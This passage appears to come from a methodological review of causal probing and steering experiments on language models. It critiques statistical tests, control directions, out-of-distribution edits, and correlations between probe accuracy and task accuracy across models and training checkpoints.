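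In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured how much editing one property in a model's representation also changes another. They edited BERT's representation of whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, then checked the same property for another noun that often stands just before the verb, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys". The edit should not change this second property. They trained separate probes on data in which the two properties were independent, and used them to score completeness (how fully the target property changed) and selectivity (how well the other property was preserved) from 0 to 1.

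In the last layer, three methods based on a probe's gradient scored between 0.73 and 0.89 for completeness but only between 0.37 and 0.40 for selectivity. A method that moves the hidden state across the boundaries of linear probes scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity. The gradient methods did better in earlier layers and had the best combined scores up to layer 9. Canby and colleagues used nonlinear probes and capped the size of the edits, so we can infer little from their figures about the size of the spillover for cities. Their results still show that an edit can succeed on its target while badly disturbing a correlated property.

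The random-noise comparison for the country classifier can show that the edit's size alone does not explain the result, but it cannot show whether longitude or country was responsible. In a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, a random change typically has only about one sixty-fourth of its length along any given direction, and it is as likely to lower a logit as to raise it. Random noise therefore does not systematically change either longitude or country.

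Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, point out that a probe's boundary may differ from the way the model encodes and uses the property. Their method makes the edit without a probe, by following the gradient of the difference between two answers' logits, such as those for "are" and "is". On sentences like those that Canby and colleagues used, it scored 0.81 for selectivity in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, against 0.33 and 0.41 for two probe-gradient methods. This makes it a good tool for steering, but it can't test whether the model relies on a property, because an edit along the model's logit gradient changes the answer by construction, whatever the model uses to reach it.

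According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), if removing property A has the same effect on a model's behaviour as removing property B, the experiment cannot show which property the model was using.

### Two steady curves will correlate

Gradient descent lowers the probing loss at nearly every step by design, so any other quantity that drifts in one direction over the same steps will correlate strongly with it. For example, if the loss falls by 10 percent per step and an unrelated quantity closes 5 percent of the remaining gap to its ceiling per step, their correlation over 80 steps is −0.95. The negative correlation over successive steps that Chen and colleagues describe as clear, consistent and robust could therefore appear even if the model doesn't use the probed property.

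The 80 points are also not independent trials. The starting state, the probe and the target determine every later point, so a smooth curve provides little more evidence than its two endpoints. Repeating the edit on more cities gives a better estimate of the average change, but if country and longitude share directions, the same confound affects every city.

### Ascent moves the hidden state much farther than descent

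For a linear probe of a single coordinate with squared error, each descent step multiplies the residual by 1 − 2η|*w*|² and each ascent step multiplies it by 1 + 2η|*w*|², where η is the step size and *w* is the probe's list of weights. If 2η|*w*|² is 0.1, these factors are 0.9 and 1.1.

The residual shrinks toward zero under descent, so the probe's reading moves by at most its original error. Under ascent, the residual grows exponentially, reaching about 2,000 times its original size after 80 steps. If the probe began 8.7 degrees off, descent moves its reading by at most 8.7 degrees, while ascent moves it by nearly 18,000 degrees, or about 50 times around the globe. The hidden state moves in the same proportion.

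An imbalance of this kind could explain much of the gap in GPT-Neo's results, where the right country's logit fell about 780 times as much under ascent as it rose under descent. For a linear probe, a residual that grows by 8.7 percent per step would make the distances moved under ascent and descent differ by that factor after 80 steps. If so, the gap could be explained without supposing, as Chen and colleagues do, that the model was already close to its best.

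This is only a possibility, because Chen and colleagues do not say which probe they used in that test, and a model's logits are unlikely to keep changing in proportion so far from the starting point. The calculation also applies only to linear probes with squared error. A nonlinear probe's gradient changes with the hidden state, and the GeoDist error cannot exceed half the globe's circumference. A fair comparison would move the hidden state the same distance in each direction, rather than the same number of steps.

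### Hidden states outside their normal range

Long edits may also give the later layers a hidden state unlike any that ordinary text produces. Grant and colleagues found such states after three common types of intervention, including adding the average difference between two classes. Even recombining values from ordinary states can produce them. If ordinary states fill a circle, for example, combining the horizontal coordinate of one point on its edge with the vertical coordinate of another can give a point 1.41 radii from the centre.

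A departure from the states that ordinary inputs produce is harmless if it does not affect the later layers, but it may activate a part of the network that ordinary inputs never reach. Grant and colleagues demonstrated this with a small circuit of three units, each active only when its input is positive. The circuit outputs "class A" when any unit is active. For ordinary class-A inputs, one of two particular units produces this output, and the third is always inactive. When they added the average difference between the classes to one class-B state, the circuit output "class A" as expected, but only because the normally inactive unit had become active. An experimenter who looked only at the output would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how the circuit recognises class A.

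Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether such cases can be detected in language models of up to 7 billion parameters. They planted extra pathways that stayed inactive on all their test prompts, then switched them off to see which interventions had depended on them. Measuring how far the edited hidden state lay from ordinary ones failed to identify these interventions. In a task about pronouns, interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to produce states closer to ordinary ones than other successful interventions did, by two of the standard measures.

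A check on the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen held each unit in those layers within the range it shows in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. This usually identified successes that came through the wrong pathway, but was less reliable when every unit stayed within its range and only their combination was abnormal.

It is less clear how often this happens without planted pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions relied on later units outside their normal range. In a Qwen model, about 30 percent did on one grammatical task, but only with a method that Liu and Chen had deliberately kept away from the directions where the real signal seemed to lie. So a small edit to a hidden state probably won't work through an abnormal pathway, although it could. This conclusion does not extend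 to eighty steps of unrestrained ascent.

A simple precaution is to check that an edit has little effect on the rest of the sentence, as Giulianelli and colleagues did with their edit for verb number. In their example, the scores of the words between the subject and the verb changed by at most 0.025, while the score of the wrong verb form fell by 0.74.

### When the model uses the property but the probe misses it

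An edit can also make a property look unused when the model does use it. A hidden state might contain two copies of the longitude, with the model reading one and the probe the other. In the notation above, *W* = (0, 1) and *g* = (1, 0), so *Wg* is zero. The edit can then reduce the probe's error to zero without changing any logit, even though the model's answer depends entirely on longitude.

Tucker and colleagues found signs of such duplication in BERT. They estimated how much information each half of a word's 768-number hidden state carries about the word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. In the original model, the halves carried 2.2 and 2.6 units separately but only 2.7 together, so most of the information in each half was also in the other.

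They therefore hid a random part of the hidden state from the probe at each training step, so that it had to learn to read all the copies. Edits made with ordinary probes had weak or erratic effects on the question-answering model, and earlier work had concluded that this model did not use syntax. Edits made with the new probes had much larger effects, although these probes were less accurate. The new probes did not produce effects in every model, since two other BERT models, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, still showed no response. For a linear probe, a penalty on large weights should also help, because it spreads the weight evenly over identical copies.

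In one case with the new probes, probe error and model performance fell together. When Tucker and colleagues supplied correct structures to the question-answering model using the probes with the most masked input, the model did worse at the very lowest probing losses. They suspect that those edits had pushed the hidden states outside their normal range.

A model may also encode one property in several places for different purposes. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) found that BERT uses separate sets of directions for the number of nouns and the number of verbs. A probe trained on one would give poor directions for editing the other. A model could likewise use separate directions for a city's coordinates in the two prompts that Chen and colleagues used.

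### What would make the inference valid

To conclude that a model relies on longitude, researchers would need an edit that changes longitude without changing anything else that affects the answer. Completeness and selectivity, as Canby and colleagues define them, measure how well an edit meets this requirement. The probes used to measure them must be trained on data in which the properties are independent, or they too will fail to separate the properties. Such data is hard to get for the whole globe but feasible to get for parts of it. For example, Germany and Italy cover much the same longitudes, so a probe trained only on their cities could learn little about a city's longitude from which country it is in.

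The edited hidden state must also stay within the range where the later layers work as they do on ordinary text, and the target position must not improve accuracy merely by identifying the right country. An edit toward a chosen false position meets the second requirement if the same shift leaves some cities in their own country and moves others across a border. An edit toward the true position needs a control edit that supplies as much information about the country without giving the city's position. In both cases, researchers should compare edits of equal length and judge them by the difference in the model's answers, since the correlation over successive steps adds almost no evidence.

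The task also matters, and Lasri and colleagues require one that the model cannot solve without the property. Choosing between "goes" and "go" qualifies, because the right verb form depends on whether the subject is singular or plural. Naming a city's country fails this requirement because a model can memorise which country each city is in. A more suitable task would give the model the coordinates of an invented town and ask which of two real cities is nearer, since the model cannot have memorised the answer.

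## What a statistical test of logit changes can show

Chen and colleagues used a significance test to argue that their edits worked because the model uses the coordinates. The average change in the classifier's logit for the right country had a p-value of 4.43 × 10⁻³³, so it was almost certainly not due to chance. But the shared directions and revealing targets described in the previous section would also change that logit, and a test against chance can't distinguish their effects from those of the model relying on longitude.

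### Why researchers test logits as well as accuracy

Accuracy changes only when a different answer gets the highest logit. Suppose a model gives Japan a logit of 8.0 and China 6.5. Raising or lowering Japan's logit by 0.12 leaves the answer the same. The shift is still measurable in the logits, so they are a more sensitive measure than accuracy when the correct answer's logit is usually far above or far below its closest competitor's.

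Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, tested a direction meant to stop models from agreeing with users who are wrong. They measured its effect by the gap between the logits of two possible answers. On 1,024 new test items, adding the direction to Qwen3-14B's hidden states moved the gap the intended way by 0.37 on average, with a 99 percent lower bound of 0.32, but accuracy did not reliably improve. Luo and colleagues note that accuracy depends only on whether the same gap crosses a threshold, so the two measures are not independent evidence.

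The gap is also a better measure than the right country's logit alone, which Chen and colleagues tested, because probabilities depend only on differences between logits. If an edit raised the logits of all 100 countries by the same amount, their test could give an equally small p-value even though no probability had changed.

### The Z-test and its null hypothesis

For each city *i*, let Δᵢ be the right country's logit after the edit minus its logit before. The Z-test divides the average change by its standard error:

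*z* = Δ̄ / (*s* / √*n*)

Here Δ̄ is the mean of the changes, *s* is their standard deviation and *n* is the number of cities. The null hypothesis is that the mean change is zero in the population the cities come from. *z* will lie outside ±1.96 only 5 percent of the time if this hypothesis is true, the cities are independent draws and there are enough of them for the mean to be roughly normal.

Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that the edit changed the logit on average. Chen and colleagues went further, reasoning that the mean change should be above zero if the model uses the geographical knowledge that the probe decodes, and zero otherwise. The second claim is wrong because the mean can be well above zero even when the model does not use longitude.

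This happens easily in the toy model from the previous section, which ignores a city's position within the country. Following the least-squares probe's gradient to the end raises the right country's score by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, so *z* for *n* cities is √*n*. A sample of 144 cities would give a *z* of 12, about the same as Chen and colleagues'.

The test can also miss an effect. The other probe in that example gives both numbers equal weight. With that probe, the edit raises accuracy but leaves the mean score unchanged, because halving the noise raises low scores and lowers high ones.

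*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this kind of error as a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim, and lists it among four ways research on neural networks fails. More data would only make the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise.

### How large the effect was

A p-value of 4.43 × 10⁻³³ corresponds to a *z* of about 12, whether the test is one-sided or two-sided. Dividing *z* by the square root of the number of cities gives the standardised effect, which is the mean change as a fraction of the standard deviation across cities. Chen and colleagues do not report how many cities they tested, so readers cannot calculate this effect from the p-value.

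Their cities came from SimpleMaps' *World Cities Database*. The basic edition held about 47,000 cities in March 2024, according to Baselight's *juanmah world cities*, a copy of the dataset. If they used that edition, 47,000 is a rough upper limit, since they kept only 100 countries and presumably set some cities aside for training. The accuracy gain of 0.0018 in the next-word test gives a lower limit. One extra correct answer rounds to 0.0018 only if there are at least 541 cities. If the classifier's test set was of similar size, the effect lies somewhere in this range:

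| Cities tested | Standardised effect | Implied standard deviation | Share of cities whose logit rose, if changes are normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 541 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 65% |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 1.02 | 55% |
| 47,000 | 0.06 | 2.20 | 52% |

The same p-value could therefore come from an edit that helped most cities or from one that hurt nearly as many as it helped. Chen and colleagues report a p-value of zero for the change in GPT-Neo's own predictions under descent, although the mean logit change was only 0.0118, a tenth of the classifier's. The smaller change has the smaller p-value, which can happen because a p-value also depends on how much the changes vary across cities and on the number of cities.

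### Repeated seeds and cities that share a country

Chen and colleagues tested the accuracy gain in next-word prediction by running the 80-step edit 100 times with different random seeds and applying a Z-test to the results. They do not say what the seeds changed. The edit is deterministic once the probe and the cities are fixed, so the seeds may have affected the probe's training or the choice of test cities. Either way, all 100 runs used the same model and pool of cities.

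Experimenters can keep raising *z* by running more seeds on the same cities. If the gains averaged 0.0019 with a standard deviation of 0.0005, ten seeds would give a *z* of 12 and a hundred would give 38. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, calls this error pseudoreplication, which means treating repeated measurements of one unit as if they came from independent units. A p-value near zero here shows that another run would probably produce another tiny gain, but not that the gain would hold for other cities or models.

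Testing whether the gain in accuracy would hold for other cities requires counting how many answers the edit corrected and how many it made wrong. A gain of 0.0018 on 10,000 cities is a net gain of 18 correct answers. If the edit corrected 18 answers and made none wrong, chance alone would very rarely produce that result. If it corrected 118 and made 100 wrong, chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in eight. Chen and colleagues report only the net gain.

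Cities in the same country are not independent either. They have the same right answer and lie in the same part of the world, so the probe will often misplace them in the same direction. If an edit raises the logit for one Japanese city, it will probably do so for the next. The variance of the mean then grows by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(*m* − 1)

Here *m* is the average number of cities per country and ρ is the correlation between changes within a country. With 10,000 cities in 100 countries, a correlation of 0.1 gives a design effect of 10.9, and *z* falls from 12 to 3.6. With a correlation of 0.5, *z* falls to 1.7, which is not significant at the 5 percent level. The published figures don't show which correlation is closer to the true value.

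*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate this dependence from the data. If all the cities in a country changed by the same amount, each country would count as one observation. These standard errors are too small when there are few clusters, but *GYROval* gives about 50 as the usual minimum, so 100 countries should be enough. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), however, warns against normal approximations with fewer than a few hundred data points and shows that they can also fail when questions come in clusters.

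A sign-flip test avoids the normal approximation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) applies one to differences averaged within clusters. For cities, a researcher would subtract the control edit's effect from the real edit's effect, average the differences within each country, and randomly flip the signs of the country averages many times, recomputing the overall average each time. If the two edits are equally effective, each sign is arbitrary, so the original overall average should be similar to the recomputed ones.

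### Why random noise is a weak control

Random noise is as likely to lower a logit as to raise it, so to first order its average effect is zero for every property, whether or not the model uses it. Scaling the noise to the same length as the real edit changes the spread of the results but not their average.

*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) tested 72 altered prompts on which a model failed, moving the hidden state for each one halfway toward the hidden state from the clean version of the same prompt. The right answer's lead over its rival grew by 2.153, and the model recovered in 51.4 percent of cases. Random changes of equal length increased the lead by only 0.013 and led to recovery in 2.78 percent of cases, so the direction of the change clearly mattered. But the clean hidden state differs from the altered one in every respect that the alteration affected, so the comparison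 with random changes cannot show which information made the difference.

Random changes can have a nonzero average effect when they are too large for the first-order approximation to hold. Luo and colleagues scaled random directions until they disturbed the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real direction did. On average, these random directions produced 26.5 percent of the real direction's effect on the answer gap. Matching by disruption is a harder test than matching by length, because a random vector of the same length may barely affect the output.

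### Better directions for comparison

A better test would draw many random directions and apply each one to every city. Noise drawn separately for each city averages out, but a fixed direction can consistently favour some answers. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction lowered the rate of one outcome category by 6.6 percentage points at one steering strength and by 7.8 at double that strength. The probe's direction still did much better, but one draw can't show how much the effects of random directions vary. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) drew 200 fixed directions for each of three seeds and reused them across all its test items.

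Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) found in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* that a single random draw can be misleading. When they kept only a few random directions of a hidden state, accuracy sometimes matched the original model's, with as few as three directions, and sometimes fell far below it. A researcher who made one draw and happened to get a match could wrongly conclude that a feature is irrelevant.

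Hidden states vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. Uniformly drawn random directions don't reflect this, so they also differ from a probe's direction in where they point. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) therefore built random directions with the same covariance as real hidden states. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) used a simpler method with a similar effect, making 40 directions by subtracting one real hidden state from another. These differ from a concept's direction only in that the pairs do not consistently contrast the concept.

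Another control is to train probes on shuffled labels and use those probes for the edits. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared real steering directions with directions from shuffled labels, random directions of equal length and random directions matched for disruption. The real directions changed behaviour by an average of 0.124 on the paper's scale, and all three kinds of control had effects near zero.

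Shuffling coordinates among all the cities destroys information about both country and position, so the real edit will do better than the shuffled ones if either affects the answer. Shuffling only among cities in the same country destroys just the position within the country. If the real edit does no better than edits made with the probes and shuffled targets from this within-country shuffle, the experiment provides no evidence that the model uses anything finer than the country.

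Researchers can also train probes for other properties that correlate with the answer, such as a city's main language or its continent. They would then edit each city's representation toward its true language or continent, using edits of the same length as the longitude edits. If correcting the language raises the right country's logit as much as correcting the longitude does, the original result does not favour longitude over language as the property the model uses.

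### Counting the controls that do as well

With a set of control directions, a researcher can calculate a p-value without assuming a normal distribution:

*p* = (1 + *b*) / (*N* + 1)

*N* is the number of controls, and *b* is the number of controls whose effect is at least as large as the real edit's. The extra 1s count the real edit, because under the null hypothesis it is one more draw from the same set. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives a proof and the conditions under which the formula is exact. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) shows that leaving out the extra 1s understates the p-value by about 1/*N*, and that many software packages report impossible p-values of zero as a result.

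With *N* controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*N* + 1). Ten controls can't give a p-value below 0.09, even if the real edit beats them all by a wide margin. Twenty can give one just below 0.05, and 200 can give one of 0.005.

When only a few rearrangements are possible, a permutation test cannot give a small p-value. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) tested whether labels explained the similarities among a handful of directions. For one comparison, four directions could be split into two pairs in only three ways, so the smallest possible p-value was about one third. The p-value was 0.332 in all four models, even though the effect was large, between 1.7 and 1.9 standard deviations. The paper sensibly relies on the size of the effect and its consistency across models instead.

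Luo and colleagues computed a direction by averaging the differences between the hidden states of paired prompts, then compared its effect with those of three kinds of control, using 320 of each. To make one kind, they randomly reversed some of the pairs before averaging, which is a form of label shuffling. None of the 320 uniformly random directions matched the real direction's effect, so *p* was 1/321, or 0.009 after a correction for comparing three kinds of control. Four of the reversed-pair directions matched it, so *p* was 5/321, or 0.016, which was above the preset threshold of 0.01.

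All four pointed nearly the same way as the real direction, with cosines above 0.80 (identical directions have a cosine of 1 and perpendicular ones 0). About a quarter of the reversed-pair directions had cosines above 0.5. Reversing pairs had left much of the real direction in place, so the failure is weak evidence against that direction. For longitude, it matters more that a weakly aligned direction can still have a large effect. Across all the controls, directions with a cosine of only about 0.3 produced 73 percent of the real effect. If other models behave similarly, an edit along a longitude probe could beat every random direction merely because the probe points partly toward the country.

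### Two studies from 2026

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) avoided testing a mean in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, which studies how models assign responsibility and blame on a four-step scale from "no" to "high". They trained probes for five factors, including whether a person acted intentionally, and removed from each probe's direction the part it shared with the other four. They then pushed hidden states along each direction. Pushing toward "intentional" should raise the model's judgment on the scale, and pushing the other way should lower it.

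A question counted as a success only if every possible push moved the judgment further in the predicted direction than the comparison did, with ties counting as failures. Yu and colleagues then tested whether more than half of the questions succeeded. If *S* of *N* questions succeed, the exact binomial p-value is the chance of at least *S* heads in *N* tosses of a fair coin. With 100 questions, a p-value below 0.01 requires at least 63 successes. Yu and colleagues required a p-value below 0.01 in each of three comparisons, with the unedited model, a random direction and a direction from a shuffled-label probe.

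Of 50 combinations of model, factor and task, 33 passed all three tests at 60 percent of the models' depth, compared with six at 20 percent and nine at the last layer. Passing all three is harder than showing a non-zero mean, because a tiny average shift can't pass however many questions there are. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their p-values ignore the dependence between questions about the same scenario. There is also a confound like the one between longitude and country. They edited the hidden state from which the model was about to produce its judgment, and the direction for intention may overlap with one for "high blame", since they removed its overlap with the other factors but not with the judgment.

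In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) changed a model's hidden states along a direction for numerical size while the model judged which of two quantities was larger, and used ten random directions as controls. In an early layer of Llama-3-8B, changes along the size direction shifted the answer's probability 4.07 times as much as changes along the random directions did on average. In a later layer, the ratio was 1.22. These ratios describe the size of the effect, but a test with ten controls can't give a p-value below 0.09. A claim of significance at the 5 percent level would need at least nine more controls.

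### Choosing a layer and testing many things

Cacioli had planned to choose a layer by how well the probe fitted, but the probe had 4,096 weights and only 26 numbers to fit, so it fitted perfectly at every layer. Error on held-out examples is a safer guide. Choosing the layer with the largest effect on the answers has a different problem: when many layers are tested, the largest effect can look impressive by chance.

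GPT-Neo has 24 layers. If an edit had no real effect and the layers' results were independent, testing each layer at the 5 percent level would give at least one significant result 71 percent of the time. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 24 layers, the threshold becomes 0.0021, which requires at least 479 control directions. Researchers can also choose the layer using some countries and test it on the others. Or they can compare the real direction's largest effect over all layers with each control direction's largest effect over all layers.

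The Holm correction is less strict than Bonferroni because it relaxes the significance threshold after each significant result. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, steering at one strength gave 95 percent intervals that excluded zero in both directions, but both corrected p-values were 0.0549, so neither result met the study's criterion.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a study in which tests on a dead fish's brain scan, not corrected for multiple comparisons, seemed to find responses to social emotions. The paper reports a similar demonstration that correlated many features of the hidden states of a BERT with random weights with whether film reviews were positive. Several correlations reached p < 0.05 although the network had learned nothing. Chen and colleagues' comparison of distances between countries may have the same problem. They report significant correlations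 for five of 20 countries. Chance alone would produce one on average, but the tests are not independent because every distance involves two countries.

The main result does not have this problem, because its p-value of 4.43 × 10⁻³³ would remain significant after correction for any plausible number of tests. The result's weaknesses are the dependence between cities and the choice of null hypothesis.

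### Testing the whole pattern of answers

A hypothesis about location predicts how every country's logit should change. Chen and colleagues mapped the changes for their edit of Tokyo toward Buenos Aires but did not test the pattern. A simple test would be to subtract the average change over all countries, and then correlate each country's remaining change with how much closer the edit brought the city to that country. The average is subtracted because a shift common to all countries doesn't affect the answer.

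To get a p-value, one could shuffle the countries' positions many times and recalculate the correlation each time. But the logits of neighbouring countries tend to change together, so shuffling freely would make almost any regional pattern look significant. Shuffling only within continents is a stricter test. Even then, a significant result would not rule out that the probe merely adds up country directions.

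A test is more informative when it includes cases where the rival explanations predict opposite results. Luo and colleagues used 64 facts, each in one prompt where the user was wrong and another where the user was right. When the user was wrong, their direction improved the score in all four combinations of two models and two scoring methods, which is the result most studies would report. In three of the four, it also made the model do worse when the user was right, as one would expect if the direction just made the model disagree.

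For cities, the rival explanations make different predictions about the effect of distance from a border. A researcher could push each French city's hidden state east along the longitude probe and record how far it must go before the model answers "Germany". If the model uses longitude, cities in western France should need a longer push than cities near the German border. In the toy model, the length of the push depends only on the country signal and does not correlate with distance from the border. The researcher can test for this correlation by shuffling the distances among cities in the same country to get a p-value.

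A positive result would still need checking, because the model may associate cities near a border less strongly with their own country for reasons other than location. Texts about Strasbourg mention Germany more often than texts about Nantes do, so the model might switch its answer for Strasbourg sooner without using the city's longitude. Comparing cities that texts link equally often to the neighbouring country would reduce this problem.

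## Correlations across models and training checkpoints

Chen and colleagues changed a probe's error by editing hidden states. Other researchers compare probe accuracy with task accuracy across models, or across training checkpoints of one model, without editing hidden states. This avoids the risk that an edit pushes a hidden state outside its normal range or supplies the answer. But two models differ in many ways besides how well they represent one property, and any of those differences could affect their task accuracy.

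### General competence as a common cause

A model with more parameters or more training usually answers more questions correctly, and its hidden states usually carry more information that a probe can read. Because both improvements depend on general competence, probe accuracy and task accuracy can rise together even if the model doesn't use the probed property for the task.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, measured how strongly probe results depend on model size. They trained linear probes to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they counted how often a probe clearly outperformed one trained on shuffled labels. For probes on the last token of the sentence, this success rate ranged from 8 to 94 percent across models, and the number of parameters explained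 59 percent of the variation.

If competence *C* is the only link between probe accuracy *P* and task accuracy *A*, the correlation between them is

*r*(*P*, *A*) = *r*(*P*, *C*) · *r*(*A*, *C*)

Explaining 59 percent of the variance corresponds to a correlation of 0.77. If accuracy on some task were just as closely tied to model size, size alone would produce a correlation of 0.59 between the probe results and task accuracy. Across 25 models, that correlation has a p-value of about 0.002, so it would be statistically significant whether or not the models use the property.

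### A model that learns to write programs

Comparing checkpoints of one model keeps its size and design fixed, but the model still becomes more competent as training proceeds. Jin and Rinard (2024) found one of the strongest correlations of this kind in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on 500,000 random programs for a robot on an eight-by-eight grid. The programs used five commands: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Each training example showed five starting grids, the same grids after the program had run, and then the program, but never where the robot was while the program ran. By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4 percent of new examples.

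Jin and Rinard had the model write programs every 4,000 training steps and saved its hidden states, averaged over the layers. They trained probes on these states to predict the robot's direction, its position relative to the start and whether it faced an obstacle, then combined the three accuracies into one score. They regressed the share of correct programs on this score over the second half of training. R² (the share of variance explained) was 0.904 for a linear probe, 0.886 for a probe with one hidden layer and 0.821 for one with two, which correspond to correlations of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.91.

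The reported p-values imply that each regression used only nine checkpoints. All nine come from one training run, and both quantities rose through its last quarter, so one would expect them to correlate highly, as any two steadily rising curves would.

The correlation also depends on which checkpoints are included. About a fifth of the way through training, the model wrote the same program for all grids, which consisted of nine commands to pick up a marker. The robot never moved or turned, so a probe had little to learn and could score well, even though only about a tenth of the model's programs were correct during this phase. Including the first half of training would probably have weakened the correlation considerably.

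*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) reports that a probe's accuracy can reach its ceiling while the hidden states are still changing. At later checkpoints, probe accuracy no longer varies, so it can't correlate with task accuracy, whether or not the model uses the property.

Probe accuracy and task accuracy can also rise together even as the model fails on more of the questions the probe gets right. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested public training checkpoints of Pythia models on questions with six candidate answers. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the number of questions that the probe got right but the model got wrong grew from 75 to 225 over training, even though the model made fewer errors overall. The researchers chose the probe's layer separately at each checkpoint, which may account for some of the increase.

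### Changing what the commands mean

Jin and Rinard worried that the hidden states might contain only the starting grids and a list of commands, and that the probes might have learned to work out the robot's positions by running the programs. To test this, they changed the meanings of the commands, traced where the robot would have gone under the new meanings, and trained new probes to read those positions from the original hidden states. If the hidden states contained only the grids and commands, the new probes should do as well as the old ones.

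In one version, they swapped left and right. In the other, they gave all five commands new meanings, so that "turn right", for example, moved the robot forward. The table gives each probe's score at the end of training, with the R² from the regression in brackets:

| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All five changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 (0.904) | 57.3 (0.527) | 53.1 (0.004) |
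| One hidden layer | 79.1 (0.886) | 76.7 (0.903) | 66.7 (0.447) |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 (0.821) | 80.6 (0.843) | 76.1 (0.681) |

The probes did best with the real meanings, and Jin and Rinard reject the idea that the hidden states hold only a list of commands. But the correlations distinguish the real meanings from altered ones much less clearly. For both nonlinear probes, the score with left and right swapped predicted the share of correct programs slightly better than the real score did. Computing where the robot would be if left meant right would not have helped the model. A nonlinear probe could compute that position by reflecting the real route, and its score would then rise along with the real one. A correlation of 0.95 between a probe's accuracy and a model's performance is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the probed property rather than a related one.

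The comparison of scores also has problems, because the prompt already shows the grid that a correct program ends in. As the model improves, more final positions match those grids, and a probe could read them from the model's record of the prompt. This helps a probe trained with left and right swapped less, because the same program then usually ends somewhere else. Jin and Rinard also ran a test in which they blanked out the final grids and supplied the program. The linear probe's lead over the swapped probe fell from 5.9 points to 0.4, and the nonlinear probes' leads fell to 0.2 or less. The leads may have shrunk because the model had never seen such prompts, or because the final grids had produced much of the original lead.

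The leads over the version with all five commands changed remained between 7.0 and 12.5 points. However, that version is probably harder for any probe, because all of its commands move or turn the robot, whereas two of the original five do neither.

Like a control task, this comparison can separate the model's contribution from the probe's, but it can't show whether the model uses the information the probe reads. To test that, researchers could change the robot's direction in the hidden state halfway through a program and check whether the next commands suit the new direction, as researchers did with the state of a square in the Othello experiment.

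### Seven models that compare numbers

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) compared separate models on questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² is larger than 580. Given one worked example, seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered between 50 and 70 percent of these questions correctly. Linear classifiers trained on the models' hidden states answered 93.5 to 98.9 percent correctly.

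Every model was far less accurate than its classifier, but Yuchi and colleagues found a strong correlation across models between task accuracy and probe performance in the first three layers. The correlation held both for probes that estimated the size of a number and for probes that picked the larger of two numbers.

With only seven models, a correlation needs to be about 0.75 to reach p < 0.05, and at that value its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.96. The result also depends on the choice of layers. Yuchi and colleagues plausibly suggest that information in the upper layers arrives too late to help with the answer. But the classifier accuracies, which range from 93.5 to 98.9 percent, correlate at only about 0.45 with the models' own accuracies, which is far from significant.

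Two of the seven models, Llama-2 and Mistral, weren't really comparing the numbers. They almost always chose the second number, which was the right answer in the worked example. When Yuchi and colleagues reversed the order in the example, Llama-2 always chose the first number instead. Scores near 50 percent therefore result from copying the position of the answer in the example, and a correlation that includes these models may partly measure how well each model handles a short prompt.

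### Syntax probes and grammar tests

A much larger comparison, *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025), found almost no correlation across 32 models between how well syntax probes performed and how well the models handled English grammar. The probes reconstructed the grammatical links between the words of a sentence. The grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "aggravate" and "aggravates" after a plural subject. A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

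Across the whole test, none of the three kinds of syntax probe significantly predicted the models' accuracy. The p-values were 0.117, 0.157 and 0.998, and the adjusted R², which corrects for chance fit, was at most 0.049. The strongest of the three results corresponds to a correlation of 0.28 (95 percent confidence interval about −0.07 to 0.57), so a strong relationship is unlikely but a moderate one is still possible.

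Agarwal and colleagues also tested each of BLiMP's 13 grammatical phenomena separately. After correction for multiple tests, two of the probes predicted accuracy on one phenomenon, the agreement of words such as "himself" and "herself" with the nouns they refer to. Taken alone, this result might suggest that models use syntactic structure for that task.

The general quality of a model's hidden states might affect both the syntax probes and the grammar scores. To check for this, Agarwal and colleagues trained a control probe on something unrelated to syntax, the distance between two words in GloVe, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector whatever the sentence. They reasoned that the control probe's accuracy would depend on the general quality of the hidden states.

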